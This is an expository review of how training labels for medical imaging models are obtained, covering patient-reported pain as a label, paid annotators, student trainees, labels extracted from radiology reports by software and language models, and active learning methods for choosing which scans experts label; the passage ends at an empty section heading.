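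*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) examines in detail a 2021 study by Emma Pierson and colleagues that tested the second explanation by changing the label. The data came from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, who had answered a questionnaire about pain in each knee during everyday movements. Scores range from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The team trained a network on X-rays of 2,877 people to predict these scores, then tested it on 11,320 observations from the other 1,295.

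The network didn't abandon the radiologists entirely. Its training penalty was

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σ (feature − predicted feature)²

where the sum covers the radiologist's grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded, and λ sets how much they count. The expert labels helped the network to find useful structure in the X-rays, while the patient's report remained the main target.

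To see how much of the pain gap each measure explained, the researchers regressed pain on group membership and severity. The gap is the difference in pain that remains between two groups after accounting for severity. The table gives it in points on the pain scale.

| Gap between | No adjustment | Adjusted for the radiologist's grade | Adjusted for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
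| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Lower and higher education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologist's grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the network's score for 43%, or 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The network's finer scale doesn't fully explain its advantage. When the team divided its scores into five bins of the same sizes as the grades, the binned score still predicted pain better than the radiologist's grade did, and it matched that grade for only 49% of knees.

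The network explained less of the racial gap when the team retrained it without any Black patients. It explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times with diverse training sets of the same size.

Surgeons consider a knee replacement when both pain and visible damage are severe. If the network's score replaced the grade and the total number of knees counted as severe stayed the same, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%.

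Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers behind a neural network that predicted knee pain from X-rays, concluded in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is in the knee." He argued that the network couldn't have predicted the pain from X-rays if the pain came from elsewhere. Grote and Keeling object that the study assumes a cause inside the knee without providing a causal explanation.

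The objection is a good one, because an image can predict something without showing its cause. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on such shortcuts, cites models that used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, and another case where the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip fracture labels. Drains treat pneumothorax, so a model that relies on them will miss the patients who still need one. Similarly, someone who has avoided using a leg for years because of knee pain may lose bone, and an X-ray can show that loss whatever first caused the pain.

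Pierson and colleagues checked for several shortcuts. The network's score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education, and separately for body mass index and recruitment site, although these controls weakened the relationship somewhat. The score also did better than the grade at sites left out of training. These checks make it unlikely that scanner differences or the network's ability to infer race fully explain the score's link to pain, but they don't identify the features the network used or show that those features cause pain.

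The X-rays contained information about pain that the radiologist's grade left out, and that finding holds whatever the cause of the pain. The case for more surgery also depends on the joint being the source of the pain, since otherwise replacing it wouldn't bring relief. The study didn't test whether the newly eligible patients would benefit. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and more than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained.

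Grote and Keeling also raise the possibility that the network is less accurate for white patients, and acknowledge that this is speculative. They would accept such a model if the clinician's final decisions were fair to both groups.

Patients' reports can also be used to check a model that wasn't trained on them. In 2023, *Deep learning based phenotyping of medical images improves power for gene discovery* described a model that detected knee osteoarthritis on low-dose bone scans about as well as clinicians. It found 1,931 more cases than the health records contained, an increase of 178%. If the records were the standard, all of these would count as false positives. But the people the model identified reported more knee pain, and for longer, than those it classed as healthy, so many of the extra cases were probably real.

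Evidence from elsewhere in arthritis treatment is more modest. In *Deep learning classification models demonstrate high accuracy and clinical potential* (2025), Musbahi, Ahmed and colleagues pooled studies of models that read images taken before and after joint replacement. The models' results overlapped considerably with clinicians', and the quality of the evidence was low to moderate.

### Where the expert is still the best source

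Outcomes are seriously flawed as labels because treatment changes them. If a surgeon removes a suspicious growth before it spreads, the patient stays well, and the records pair an alarming scan with a good outcome. A model trained on those records could learn that such growths are harmless. Labels based on treatment also reflect unequal care. In Pierson and colleagues' data, Black patients' odds of having knee surgery were 0.78 times those of other patients, so a model trained to predict surgery could learn to rate their need for it as lower.

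Outcome labels also depend partly on chance. If everyone with a particular kind of scan has a 30% risk of cancer within five years, the best yes-or-no prediction for all of them is "no cancer", and it will be wrong for about 30% even if the model uses all the information in the scan. The model should therefore give a probability, and researchers should check whether about 30% of these patients develop cancer. A radiologist's label of "suspicious" is available immediately and doesn't depend on which patients later develop cancer.

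Some labels have no better source than an expert. A radiotherapist planning treatment for lung cancer needs an outline of the heart on CT to keep the radiation dose to the heart low, and no blood test or biopsy can supply one. Outlines also depend partly on convention, such as whether to include the sheath around a nerve, so a panel that agrees on a written rule is deciding the correct outline as well as estimating it. Researchers can still test whether the heart outline is useful, for example by checking whether the radiation dose calculated from it predicts which patients later develop heart disease.

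## Trainees, paid annotators and language models in place of experts

Experts don't have to make every label themselves, even though their judgement may be the best source. Many teams give part of the work to students, annotation companies or online crowdworkers, or use software to extract labels from radiologists' existing reports. These substitutes do well on tasks that mainly involve recognising something, and less well on judgements that specialists themselves find hard.

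### Paid annotators and their instructions

The largest experiments with paid annotators used a task that needs no medical training. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had 864 people outline surgical instruments in video frames from keyhole operations. Of these, 156 worked for four annotation companies and 708 were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Together they annotated 14,040 images.

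Each annotator received a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with example pictures. The team compared the outlines with a high-quality reference and counted a Dice score of zero as a severe error, meaning that the annotator had missed the instrument or outlined something else.

The longer text made no significant difference. With the pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times the odds with the short text (95% interval 0.28 to 0.50). Odds are the number of errors divided by the number of correct answers, so a 20% error rate would fall to about 8.5%. The pictures helped mainly on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. Once an annotator had found the instrument, the pictures didn't significantly improve the outline.

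Company staff outperformed the crowdworkers. In a statistical model that held other factors constant, their odds of a severe error were 0.09 times the crowd's. The raw counts differed less. With the short text, the median company made 307 severe errors and the crowd made 549. The median Dice score was 0.93 for the companies and 0.67 for the crowd.

The team's follow-up, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), covered 57,648 annotated images and explains part of this gap. About 20% of the crowd's images were spam, meaning careless outlines drawn just to collect the payment, while the companies delivered no spam. Much of the crowd's poor performance may therefore reflect weak motivation rather than poor eyesight or understanding. The companies' median cost was also 61.1% below Mechanical Turk's.

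That lower price included an internal check, in which experienced employees reviewed every outline and corrected it where they saw fit. The check improved the outlines much less than better instructions did. With the longer or illustrated instructions, it left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Most of the severe errors remained after the check.

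One likely reason is that the checkers worked from the same instructions as the annotators, so they had no better idea how to treat an unusual case. The researchers also declined to answer the companies' questions about the instructions, to keep the comparison fair. A client would normally answer them, and the check might then be more effective.

The illustrated instructions in the 2024 study were also longer, with 961 words against 446 in the longer text and 168 in the short one. The extra words probably don't explain the gain, because lengthening the text from 168 to 446 words had brought no improvement.

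Neither experiment shows that company staff could label a disease. A metal instrument looks unlike anything else in the abdomen, surgeons wouldn't disagree about whether it was there, and someone who has seen a picture of one knows what to look for. A picture of one faint pneumonia helps much less in judging the next faint patch, since even radiologists often disagree about those.

### Students and trainees

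Fractures are harder to recognise than instruments, but students can quickly learn to find them. Nagy, Marterer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning rate of students detecting and annotating pediatric wrist fractures*, recruited nine medical students and one high-school student, none of whom had specific experience of children's wrist fractures. They worked as three pairs and four individuals, drawing boxes around fractures on 100 X-rays a day for ten working days. A paediatric radiologist discussed the previous day's mistakes with everyone except one medical student, who served as a control.

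The team scored detection with F1, which applies the Dice formula to fractures instead of voxels. It scored the boxes by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A score of 1 is perfect on both measures.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding fractures, with daily feedback | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Finding fractures, without feedback | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
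| Placing the box, with daily feedback | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Placing the box, without feedback | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Most of the improvement in detection came after a single feedback session. The high-school student's detection score rose from 0.56 to 0.96. On the last day, the three pairs and three individuals who received feedback missed 17 fractures in 600 images, while the control student missed 39 in 100. The students improved much less at placing boxes to mark how far an injury extended.

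On day 1, the radiologists spent 22.7 seconds per image correcting the students' work, slightly longer than the 21 or 22 seconds they needed to label an image themselves. By day 10, correction took 8.9 seconds. That saves a radiologist about 3.5 hours per 1,000 images, minus the time spent on feedback, which the paper does not report. Training students therefore saves radiologists time on a large collection but probably not on a small one.

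These scores are probably somewhat generous. When the two radiologists who checked the work couldn't tell whether a bone was broken, they accepted the student's answer. They could also see the student's boxes while judging, which can sway a reviewer. There was only one control student, so the effect of feedback is hard to separate from individual talent, although the difference is large. The students found only 69% of the fractures on the X-rays they rated hardest.

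Over the whole study, the students missed 956 fractures and marked 305 that weren't there. A trainee also missed many findings in *Learning precise segmentation of neurofibrillary tangles from rapid manual point annotations* (Ghandian, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2026). Neurofibrillary tangles are clumps of tau protein inside nerve cells, which pathologists use to stage Alzheimer's disease. The trainee marked 1,476 mature tangles on slides from 22 brains in about 33 hours, clicking once on each.

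The team trained a model on these marks and noticed that many of its apparent false alarms looked like real tangles. An expert then went back over the slides, looking mainly at the places the model had flagged, and added 280 tangles in 82 minutes.

Ghandian and colleagues describe this as a miss rate of nearly 20%. The 280 additions equal 19% of the trainee's count but 16% of the 1,756 tangles known after the review, and the second figure is the better estimate of the share that the trainee missed. The true share may be higher, because the expert spent about five seconds on each section of a slide and would probably have overlooked many tangles that both the trainee and the model had missed. The expert also didn't remove any marks, so the study doesn't show how often the trainee marked something that wasn't a mature tangle.

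After the team retrained the model on the corrected labels, its F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.53, with overlapping confidence intervals. The expert had also corrected the test labels, so part of this small gain may come from more accurate test labels. The division of labour was still efficient, since the expert spent less than an hour and a half improving labels that had taken the trainee 33 hours.

### Whether experience makes better training labels

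Comparing trainees with experts assumes that a more experienced reader's labels produce a better model. Nomura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Performance changes due to differences among annotating radiologists for training data* with two programs. One detects lung nodules on CT, and the other detects aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels.

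For each program, twelve radiologists, from residents to board-certified specialists, independently marked the same 75 cases. The team retrained the program separately on each radiologist's marks, producing twelve versions, and then repeated the process with another 75 cases. It tested every version on the same 100 cases, which senior radiologists had labelled.

The versions differed in accuracy. For four of the radiologists, retraining on their labels made the nodule program worse than it was at the start, and three of those four were board-certified. The team found no direct relationship between a radiologist's experience and the program's performance.

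One possible explanation is that the test labels reflected the habits of the senior radiologists who made them. A program trained by an equally skilled radiologist with different habits would then score lower, as happened when Nichyporuk and colleagues tested models on another trial's outlines. Chance may also have played a part, because the training sets were small and each radiologist's labels produced only one version of the program at each stage. All twelve annotators were radiologists or radiology residents, so the result doesn't show that medical training is unnecessary or how a layperson's labels would have performed.

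Nomura and colleagues also merged the marks of two or three radiologists. For nodules, the merged labels gave slightly but not significantly better results than a single radiologist's. For aneurysms, they gave worse results, significantly so for the residents and for the whole group. The researchers suggest this is partly because radiologists overlook many aneurysms. In their group's earlier studies, radiologists found 77% of lung nodules but only 64% of aneurysms.

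Merging radiologists' marks can lose aneurysms. If each radiologist finds 64% of aneurysms and misses the rest independently of the others, keeping only the marks on which two radiologists agree retains about 41% (0.64 × 0.64). The team kept a mark if the third radiologist and at least one of the other two had made it, which would retain about 56%. An ordinary two-out-of-three majority would retain about 70%.

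But missed aneurysms can't be the whole explanation. Keeping every mark made by either of two radiologists would retain 87% of the aneurysms, yet those labels, which also include both readers' false alarms, did not perform significantly better than the other merged labels. The radiologists' detection rates were probably higher than 64%, because they revised their marks after seeing the program's suggestions.

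### Labels from written reports

Radiologists have already recorded their opinion of millions of images in the reports they write for other doctors, and software can turn those opinions into labels. It searches each report for words that name a finding, works out whether the radiologist described that finding as present, absent or only suspected, and attaches the resulting label to the image.

*Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* describes how software labelled the reports for the ChestX-ray14 collection. The software looked for 14 diseases, excluded negated or uncertain mentions, and labelled a report "normal" if it found no disease. The method costs very little per image and made it possible to label MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston.

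Negation is a common source of error. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show a MIMIC-CXR report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia.

Hedged phrases in a report, such as "cannot exclude effusion", are hard to label because they mean neither yes nor no. CheXpert has a separate label for uncertain findings, while ChestX-ray14 often reduces them to yes or no. A report also covers a whole examination, which may include a front and a side view. Software that copies the report's labels to both images may label one with a finding visible only on the other.

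Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question, and may not mention a finding that is old, minor or irrelevant to that question. Software that treats unmentioned findings as absent then labels the image incorrectly.

To see how often the labels were wrong, Rafferty and Rajan asked two board-certified radiologists to review 120 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. Each radiologist accepted between 49% and 59% of the labels in each collection. The researchers then checked the original report wherever at least one radiologist had rejected the label. In CheXpert, the report supported the radiologists in 64 of 70 such cases, and the pattern in MIMIC-CXR was similar. Most of the errors therefore arose when the software converted the reports into labels.

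These percentages aren't the error rates of the two collections, because the sample contained equal numbers of each label, although some labels are much rarer than others. The sample also mainly tested whether labelled diseases were present, so it provides little information about diseases the labels omit.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the labels were reviewed. Rafferty and Rajan, on a radiologist's advice, treated the software's label "lung lesion" as "lung cancer", a narrower claim. The two reviewers accepted the "lung cancer" label in only 15% to 40% of cases. Without it, their agreement with the labels would be 52% to 65%, which is still low. The reviewers also disagreed with each other on about 20% of the images, so no single set of labels could have satisfied both.

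### Effect on other hospitals' images

Label errors matter most if they make models worse. In *Detection of Pneumothorax with Deep Learning Models*, Hallinan, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained three types of network to detect a collapsed lung, using report-derived labels and, separately, labels from four radiologists who had relabelled nearly all of ChestX-ray14.

The comparison is informative because both sets of labels belong to the same collection of images. Models often lose accuracy at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to labels, such as different scanners. In Rafferty and Rajan's tests, one network's AUC fell from 0.944 on the Spanish collection it was trained on to 0.646 on CheXpert.

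Health Imaging's *Why deep learning trained on radiologist-labeled data may be worth added time* reports that the networks trained on the radiologists' labels scored higher on X-rays from the original collection than those trained on report-derived labels. They also did better on 525 X-rays from an emergency department in Singapore, where the performance of the networks trained on report-derived labels dropped markedly.

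About 4.7% of the X-rays were positive in each set of labels, so counting positives wouldn't have revealed the problem. One possible explanation is that the errors taught the networks something specific to the original hospital. For example, software might misread a report that a drain has cleared a collapsed lung and label the X-ray as positive. Enough labels like that would teach a network to look for drains.

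Better labels also took a lot of time to produce. If each X-ray took six seconds, as it did for the readers who sorted X-rays into normal and abnormal, relabelling about 110,000 would take more than 180 hours. Hallinan and colleagues noted that report-derived labels already give reasonable performance, so developers have to decide whether the improvement is worth the time.

### Language models that extract labels

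*The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025) explains that, until recently, a language model had to be trained separately for each task to convert reports into labels. Large language models can do this from written instructions, and they handle varied phrasing better than fixed rules do, although extracting labels from a report isn't trivial even for people.

Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2023), in *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, compared six people's labels for 200 reports with the consensus of experienced radiologists. They measured agreement with a correlation on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For findings that were present, a radiologist with six years' experience scored 0.77, a radiologist with two years' experience and a medical student both scored 0.71, and a doctor from another specialty scored 0.64. A radiographer, who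 takes X-rays but doesn't normally interpret them, scored 0.57 despite 15 years' experience. Each role had only one or two people, so the differences may reflect the individuals rather than their roles.

Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (*Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to look for errors in CT-RATE, a large public collection of chest CT scans with reports. They gave the language model the text of 24,434 reports and instructed it to mark each of 18 abnormalities as present or absent. Suspected findings counted as present, and unmentioned ones as absent.

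The model's labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. Agreement was only 79.4% for enlarged lymph nodes, with a kappa of 0.31, and this category accounted for about a third of all disagreements.

Radiologists then reviewed a sample of the disputes. They sided with the model in 72 of 97 general disputes, excluding three in which both labels were acceptable, and in 91 of 99 disputes about lymph nodes. Some of the existing labels were apparently positive for disease just because a small lymph node was mentioned.

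The overall improvement was much smaller, because disputes were uncommon. On 100 randomly chosen reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, kappa was 0.923 for the existing labels, 0.940 for GPT-5.4's labels and 0.951 for a majority vote of three language models. Accepting GPT-5.4's answer in every general dispute would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one in about a quarter of cases.

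The disputes are still a good guide to which labels a radiologist should review. They made up less than 4% of the labels, so reviewing only those takes far less time than reviewing everything, but it misses cases where the existing label and the model's label are wrong in the same way.

### Checking extracted labels against the image

The radiologists who reviewed CT-RATE checked its labels against the reports, not the scans. For REVEAL-CXR, Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to extract findings from X-ray reports, and a smaller model to sort these into 12 labels. Seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions then reviewed the suggested labels, seeing the X-rays but not the reports. Three radiologists reviewed each X-ray, and for 619 of the 1,000 X-rays, at least two did not fully accept the labels.

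An X-ray passed only if the radiologists accepted its whole set of labels, so the 38% pass rate doesn't mean that 62% of the individual labels were wrong. The team had also deliberately chosen 700 X-rays with two or more suggested findings. If each of the 12 labels were right 92% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would be right for 37% of X-rays, which is close to the 38% that passed.

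The study can't show why the radiologists rejected a set of labels. The first model may have misread the report, or the second may have put a finding in the wrong category. The report's author may also have known the patient's history or compared the image with earlier X-rays. Sometimes radiologists interpret the same image differently. For airspace opacity, a pale patch in the lung, agreement between individual radiologists and the majority had a kappa of only 0.48, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for most other findings.

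Wei and colleagues kept the 381 X-rays whose labels at least two radiologists fully accepted, then chose 200 of them as a test set, giving priority to rare findings and to X-rays with several findings. Half of the test set is public, and the Radiological Society of North America holds back the other half to test models independently. Requiring agreement makes the labels more trustworthy but removes many of the X-rays on which experts disagree. A model may therefore score higher on the 200 than it would on the original 1,000.

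### What a report can't supply

Even a language model that extracted every statement correctly would reproduce the report's omissions. Suppose 10% of CT scans show a small hernia, and radiologists mention it in 60% of those cases. Perfect extraction would give the right label for 96% of scans but miss 40% of the hernias. Checking the labels against the reports, as Yamagishi and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal these errors because the reports don't mention the missed hernias.

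A project could label unmentioned findings as "unknown" instead of "absent". This is more accurate but leaves far fewer negative examples for training, since radiologists explicitly rule out only some diseases in each report. Someone who knows how radiologists write would have to decide which unmentioned findings can safely be labeled "absent". Radiologists would rarely leave out a large collapsed lung, for example, but they might not mention an old scar.

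Reports also give little detail about exact location. The phrase "a nodule in the right upper lobe" narrows the search to part of one lung, but a person or another program still has to find the nodule on the scan and outline it.

The radiologist who wrote the report may also be mistaken, and a language model that has only the text can't detect this. But the radiologist may know things that the image doesn't show. In the MIMIC-CXR report that the software mislabelled as pneumonia, the radiologist attributed an abnormal outline in the middle of the chest to the patient's known lymphoma. Someone labelling the X-ray alone could see the outline but might not identify its cause. A label based on the report can therefore be more accurate than one based on a fresh reading of the X-ray, but an image model trained on it has to learn a diagnosis that the X-ray may not fully reveal.

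### The work left for experts

Teams can delegate tasks that people can learn from examples and that an expert can check quickly, such as outlining instruments, marking clear fractures or making a first pass over a slide. Language models can extract findings that a report states explicitly. But an expert still has to define the labels. In CT-RATE, for example, disputes about lymph nodes arose because the project didn't specify how large a node must be to count as abnormal.

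Experts should also choose the example pictures in the instructions, especially of unusual cases, because these helped annotators more than longer text did. Publishing the instructions lets other researchers see what the labels mean. Rädsch and colleagues found in 2022 that 76% of recent competitions registered with MICCAI, a large medical imaging society, had not reported their instructions, although the society's guideline asks for them.

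Hard cases need an expert too, and annotators can help find them by rating the difficulty of each image. In Nagy and colleagues' study, students found 83% to 90% of fractures on images they rated easy or very easy, compared with 69% on the hardest. Teams can also look for cases where a trainee and a model disagree, or where two ways of extracting labels give different results. These methods miss errors that an annotator makes confidently and the software repeats.

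An expert can catch some labeling errors by reviewing a random sample. If the expert checks 60 labels and finds no mistakes, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. For a rare disease, the expert should check positive and negative labels separately. If only 2% of images are positive, a random sample of 60 will contain about one positive image, which is too few to show whether the positive labels are reliable.

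Replacing experts does the most harm in test sets, because labelling mistakes there distort the measured performance of every model. Test sets are also much smaller than training sets, so expert labelling is more affordable. CheXpert's developers, for example, used software to label most of the collection and reserved radiologists for the test set.

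## Choosing which images the expert labels

Trainees and software can do much of the labelling, but experts still have time for only part of a large collection. The simplest way to choose that part is at random. Active learning uses the model being trained to select images, because some should improve it more than others.

Early reports were very optimistic. Bangert, Moon and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Active Learning Performance in Labeling Radiology Images Is 90% Effective* that a model had learned virtually everything in a dataset once people had labelled about 10% of it. The model could then label the rest for a radiologist to check. On one dataset of 50,286 breast cancer images, labelling 16% gave an accuracy of 85%. At that accuracy, about 6,300 of the automatic labels for the other 42,241 images would be wrong. Later tests with more datasets and stronger comparisons found smaller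 gains.

### The loop

Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025), in *nnActive*, built a test bench for active learning on 3D scans. One of its datasets has 225 training CT scans of patients with kidney tumours. The expert labels patches, which are blocks measuring 64 voxels along each side, instead of whole scans. With a budget of 1,000 patches, the loop runs like this:

1. An expert outlines the kidneys, tumours and cysts in 200 starting patches. Every type of structure appears in at least two of them.
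2. The software trains five copies of a segmentation network, each on a different four-fifths of the labelled data.
3. The five networks predict a label for each voxel in the unlabelled parts of the scans. A formula turns their uncertainty into a score for each patch.
4. The expert labels the 200 patches with the highest scores.
5. The software trains five new networks from scratch on all the patches labelled so far, because updating the old ones tends to give worse results. It then returns to step 3.

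The loop ends when the budget runs out, or earlier if accuracy stops improving. The 1,000 patches cover about 0.8% of the voxels in the training scans.

### Entropy and BALD

The most common score is predictive entropy, which measures how undecided the networks are. If p is the average probability of "tumour" that the networks give a voxel, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when the average prediction is certain and 1 bit, its maximum, when p is 0.5. A patch's score is the average entropy of its voxels.

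An average of 0.5 can mean that every network predicts 0.5, or that half the networks are sure the voxel is tumour and half are sure it isn't. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) distinguishes these cases:

BALD = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

The table shows both scores for two candidate networks.

| Network A | Network B | Entropy of the average | Average of the two entropies | BALD |
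|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Entropy ranks the top three rows equally. In the first row, both networks predict that the label could go either way, so the expert's answer won't favour one network over the other. In the third row, the answer will show that one of them is wrong.

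Networks can learn to predict 0.5 when experts disagreed about the labels for similar training images. Suppose a training set contains 100 chest X-rays with much the same faint haze, and experts called half of them fluid. One more label would change that share by only about half a percentage point, so it would teach the model almost nothing. Ranking images by entropy would still put another such X-ray near the top of the expert's list, while ranking by BALD would put it near the bottom. A written threshold for calling the haze fluid would help more than another label.

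BALD works only if the candidate networks cover the plausible answers, and Sporring notes that a small group of networks may miss some of them. If all five networks have learned the same mistake, they will confidently give the same wrong answer, and both scores will be close to zero on the images where a correction would help most.

Choosing only the highest-scoring patches also tends to produce near-duplicates, since patches that look alike are uncertain for the same reason. Some methods add random noise to the scores to make the selection more varied.

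### Comparison with random choice

Lüth and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing patches. Five used uncertainty (entropy, BALD and three versions with added noise), and the other three were random. They tested these methods on scans of the heart, the kidneys, the hippocampus (a structure deep in the brain) and 15 abdominal organs, with three label budgets for each dataset. The study took more than 7,500 training runs and used stored labels instead of asking an expert.

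Plain random selection is a weak baseline for 3D scans because most of a scan is background, which leaves many patches with nothing to outline. The team therefore added two versions of random selection that oversample the structures of interest. The stronger one picks a third of its patches entirely at random and centres the rest on a randomly chosen type of structure or on its edge. In practice, someone would have to scroll to a structure such as an adrenal gland and mark a block around it. That is much quicker than outlining the gland, but finding a small tumour can be a large part of the expert's work.

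Each of the five uncertainty methods significantly beat plain random selection in more than 37% of comparisons and seldom lost to it. Against the stronger random version, only entropy won more often than it lost, and only slightly. Only one of the eight earlier studies that Lüth and colleagues reviewed had tested active learning against a random method adapted to 3D scans, so some of the gains reported before 2025 may reflect a weak comparison.

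The results depended on the anatomy. On the abdominal scans, all five uncertainty methods generally did worse than the stronger random version. They kept choosing similar patches and sometimes neglected small organs, such as the adrenal glands, so badly that the final Dice score for them was zero. On the kidney scans, the uncertainty methods did better. The random version's training patches showed mostly kidney and too little of the surrounding body, so its networks marked kidney or tumour where there was none.

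Entropy did better overall than BALD, despite BALD's theoretical advantage. One possible reason is that each scan had only one stored reference outline. The simulated expert therefore always gave the same answer, so there was no expert disagreement, which is where BALD should help. Entropy also chose patches containing a lot of organ and tumour, so it probably required the most annotation work.

Lüth and colleagues concluded that an improved random method, which needs no repeated retraining, may be enough in many practical situations. Sporring describes a similar result from a 2026 study by Torpey and colleagues. In that study, completed outlines helped the software with later images, but putting the most uncertain images first did not consistently beat a random order.

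### A method that beats the stronger baseline

Two months after *nnActive*, much the same team published *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026), which introduces ClaSP PE, a method designed to fix these faults. It starts from entropy, with two changes. For two-thirds of the patches, it multiplies the entropy by the predicted probability of each structure and selects equal numbers of patches for each, so that small organs are represented. It also adds noise to the scores, a lot in the early rounds and very little by the last.

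The team tested it on the same four datasets with three budgets and two patch sizes, which makes 24 settings. The table gives each dataset's final Dice score, averaged over its six settings.

| Method | Kidney | Abdominal organs | Heart | Hippocampus | All 24 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Random, oversampling structures | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
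| Entropy | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| ClaSP PE | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

On average, ClaSP PE beats the stronger random method by less than 0.02. It scores about 0.14 higher on the kidney scans, about 0.08 lower on the abdominal scans, and almost the same on the other two datasets. The abdominal losses came mostly from small budgets, since 200 patches shared among 15 organs is fewer than 14 per organ. Training the networks for longer reduced these losses, and ClaSP PE then beat the random method at the largest budget.

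The team also ran the method on four datasets not used in its design, with settings fixed by written rules. The last row shows the result of training on every available label.

| Method | Liver and liver tumours | 16 abdominal structures | 42 dental structures | Breast tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Random, oversampling structures | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
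| Entropy | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| ClaSP PE | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| All labels | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The ClaSP PE results are the best evidence so far that active learning can save labels in 3D segmentation. On the breast scans, ClaSP PE came within about 0.02 of full training with labels for only 0.09% of the voxels. Plain random choice was a stronger baseline than oversampling on both tumour datasets, and ClaSP PE beat it by 0.13 on the liver scans and 0.10 on the breast scans. Entropy alone did about as well as ClaSP PE on three of the four datasets.

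### Labelled patches and expert time

Counting patches treats an empty block of lung and a block full of tangled vessels as equal work. To account for this, *nnActive* relates accuracy to the number of organ and tumour voxels that the expert has to mark. This is closer to the expert's actual effort, but a method that picks almost only background can look efficient. Plain random selection scored well on this measure despite its poor Dice scores.

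Annotation time is less predictable than a voxel count. Sporring cites a 2019 study by Benenson and colleagues in which people corrected outlines by clicking. Deciding that an outline needed no clicks still took about four seconds, so an expert spends time even on a patch they leave unchanged. Later rounds took longer, probably because the remaining errors were small and hard to find.

Software can consider the expected labelling effort when choosing what the expert labels. CEREALS, a 2018 method for street photographs, predicts how many clicks each region will need and how uncertain the model is about it. In simulations, it reached 95% of the accuracy of full labelling with 17% of the clicks, while choosing by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, alone needed 34%. In a medical project called XpertLoop, choosing by entropy alone sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

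*Streamlining the annotation process by radiologists of volumetric medical images* (Ryabtsev, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses scans mainly because they should need little correction. A general-purpose model drafted outlines of liver tumours on 93 CT scans. The software then ranked the scans by the number of detected tumours of at least 10 mm, highest first, because the model usually outlines large tumours better. The team corrected 46 prioritised scans and 46 random ones, then trained a network on each set together with the same ten fully labelled scans. Both networks had a Dice score of 0.79 for tumours of at least 10 mm.

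The amount of work differed much more, with more than 360,000 wrong pixels on the tumour outlines in the random scans and about 69,000 in the prioritised scans. These counts are only estimates of the work, since the team simulated the corrections by swapping in stored labels and assumed one mouse click per pixel. Real editing tools fix many pixels at once, and the count leaves out time spent scrolling. Each set made up about half of the 93 scans, which left little room for the choice to affect accuracy, and the test set had only 15 scans. The study supports choosing easy scans to save work, but it doesn't show that easy scans would train a model as well as random ones if experts labelled far fewer scans.

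### Using the labels for another model

A labelled dataset usually outlasts the model that helped to choose it. A hospital might spend two years collecting labels with one network and then want to train a newer network on them. The dataset will be full of cases that were difficult for the old network, but different cases may be difficult for the new one. A randomly chosen set doesn't have this bias.

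*nnActive* includes an experiment close to this situation. The team trained networks for 500 epochs (units of training time) on patches chosen by networks that had trained for only 200, and compared them with 500-epoch networks that had chosen their own patches. The networks that chose their own patches had a higher final Dice score in all 20 comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.023.

The loss is small, but the old and new networks had the same design, and the loss might be larger with a different one. The experiment also doesn't show whether the loss came from a mismatch between the models or from longer training making a network better at choosing cases. A team that expects to change models could spend part of its labeling budget on randomly chosen cases, which would be useful to any successor.

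### Why the chosen cases make a poor test set

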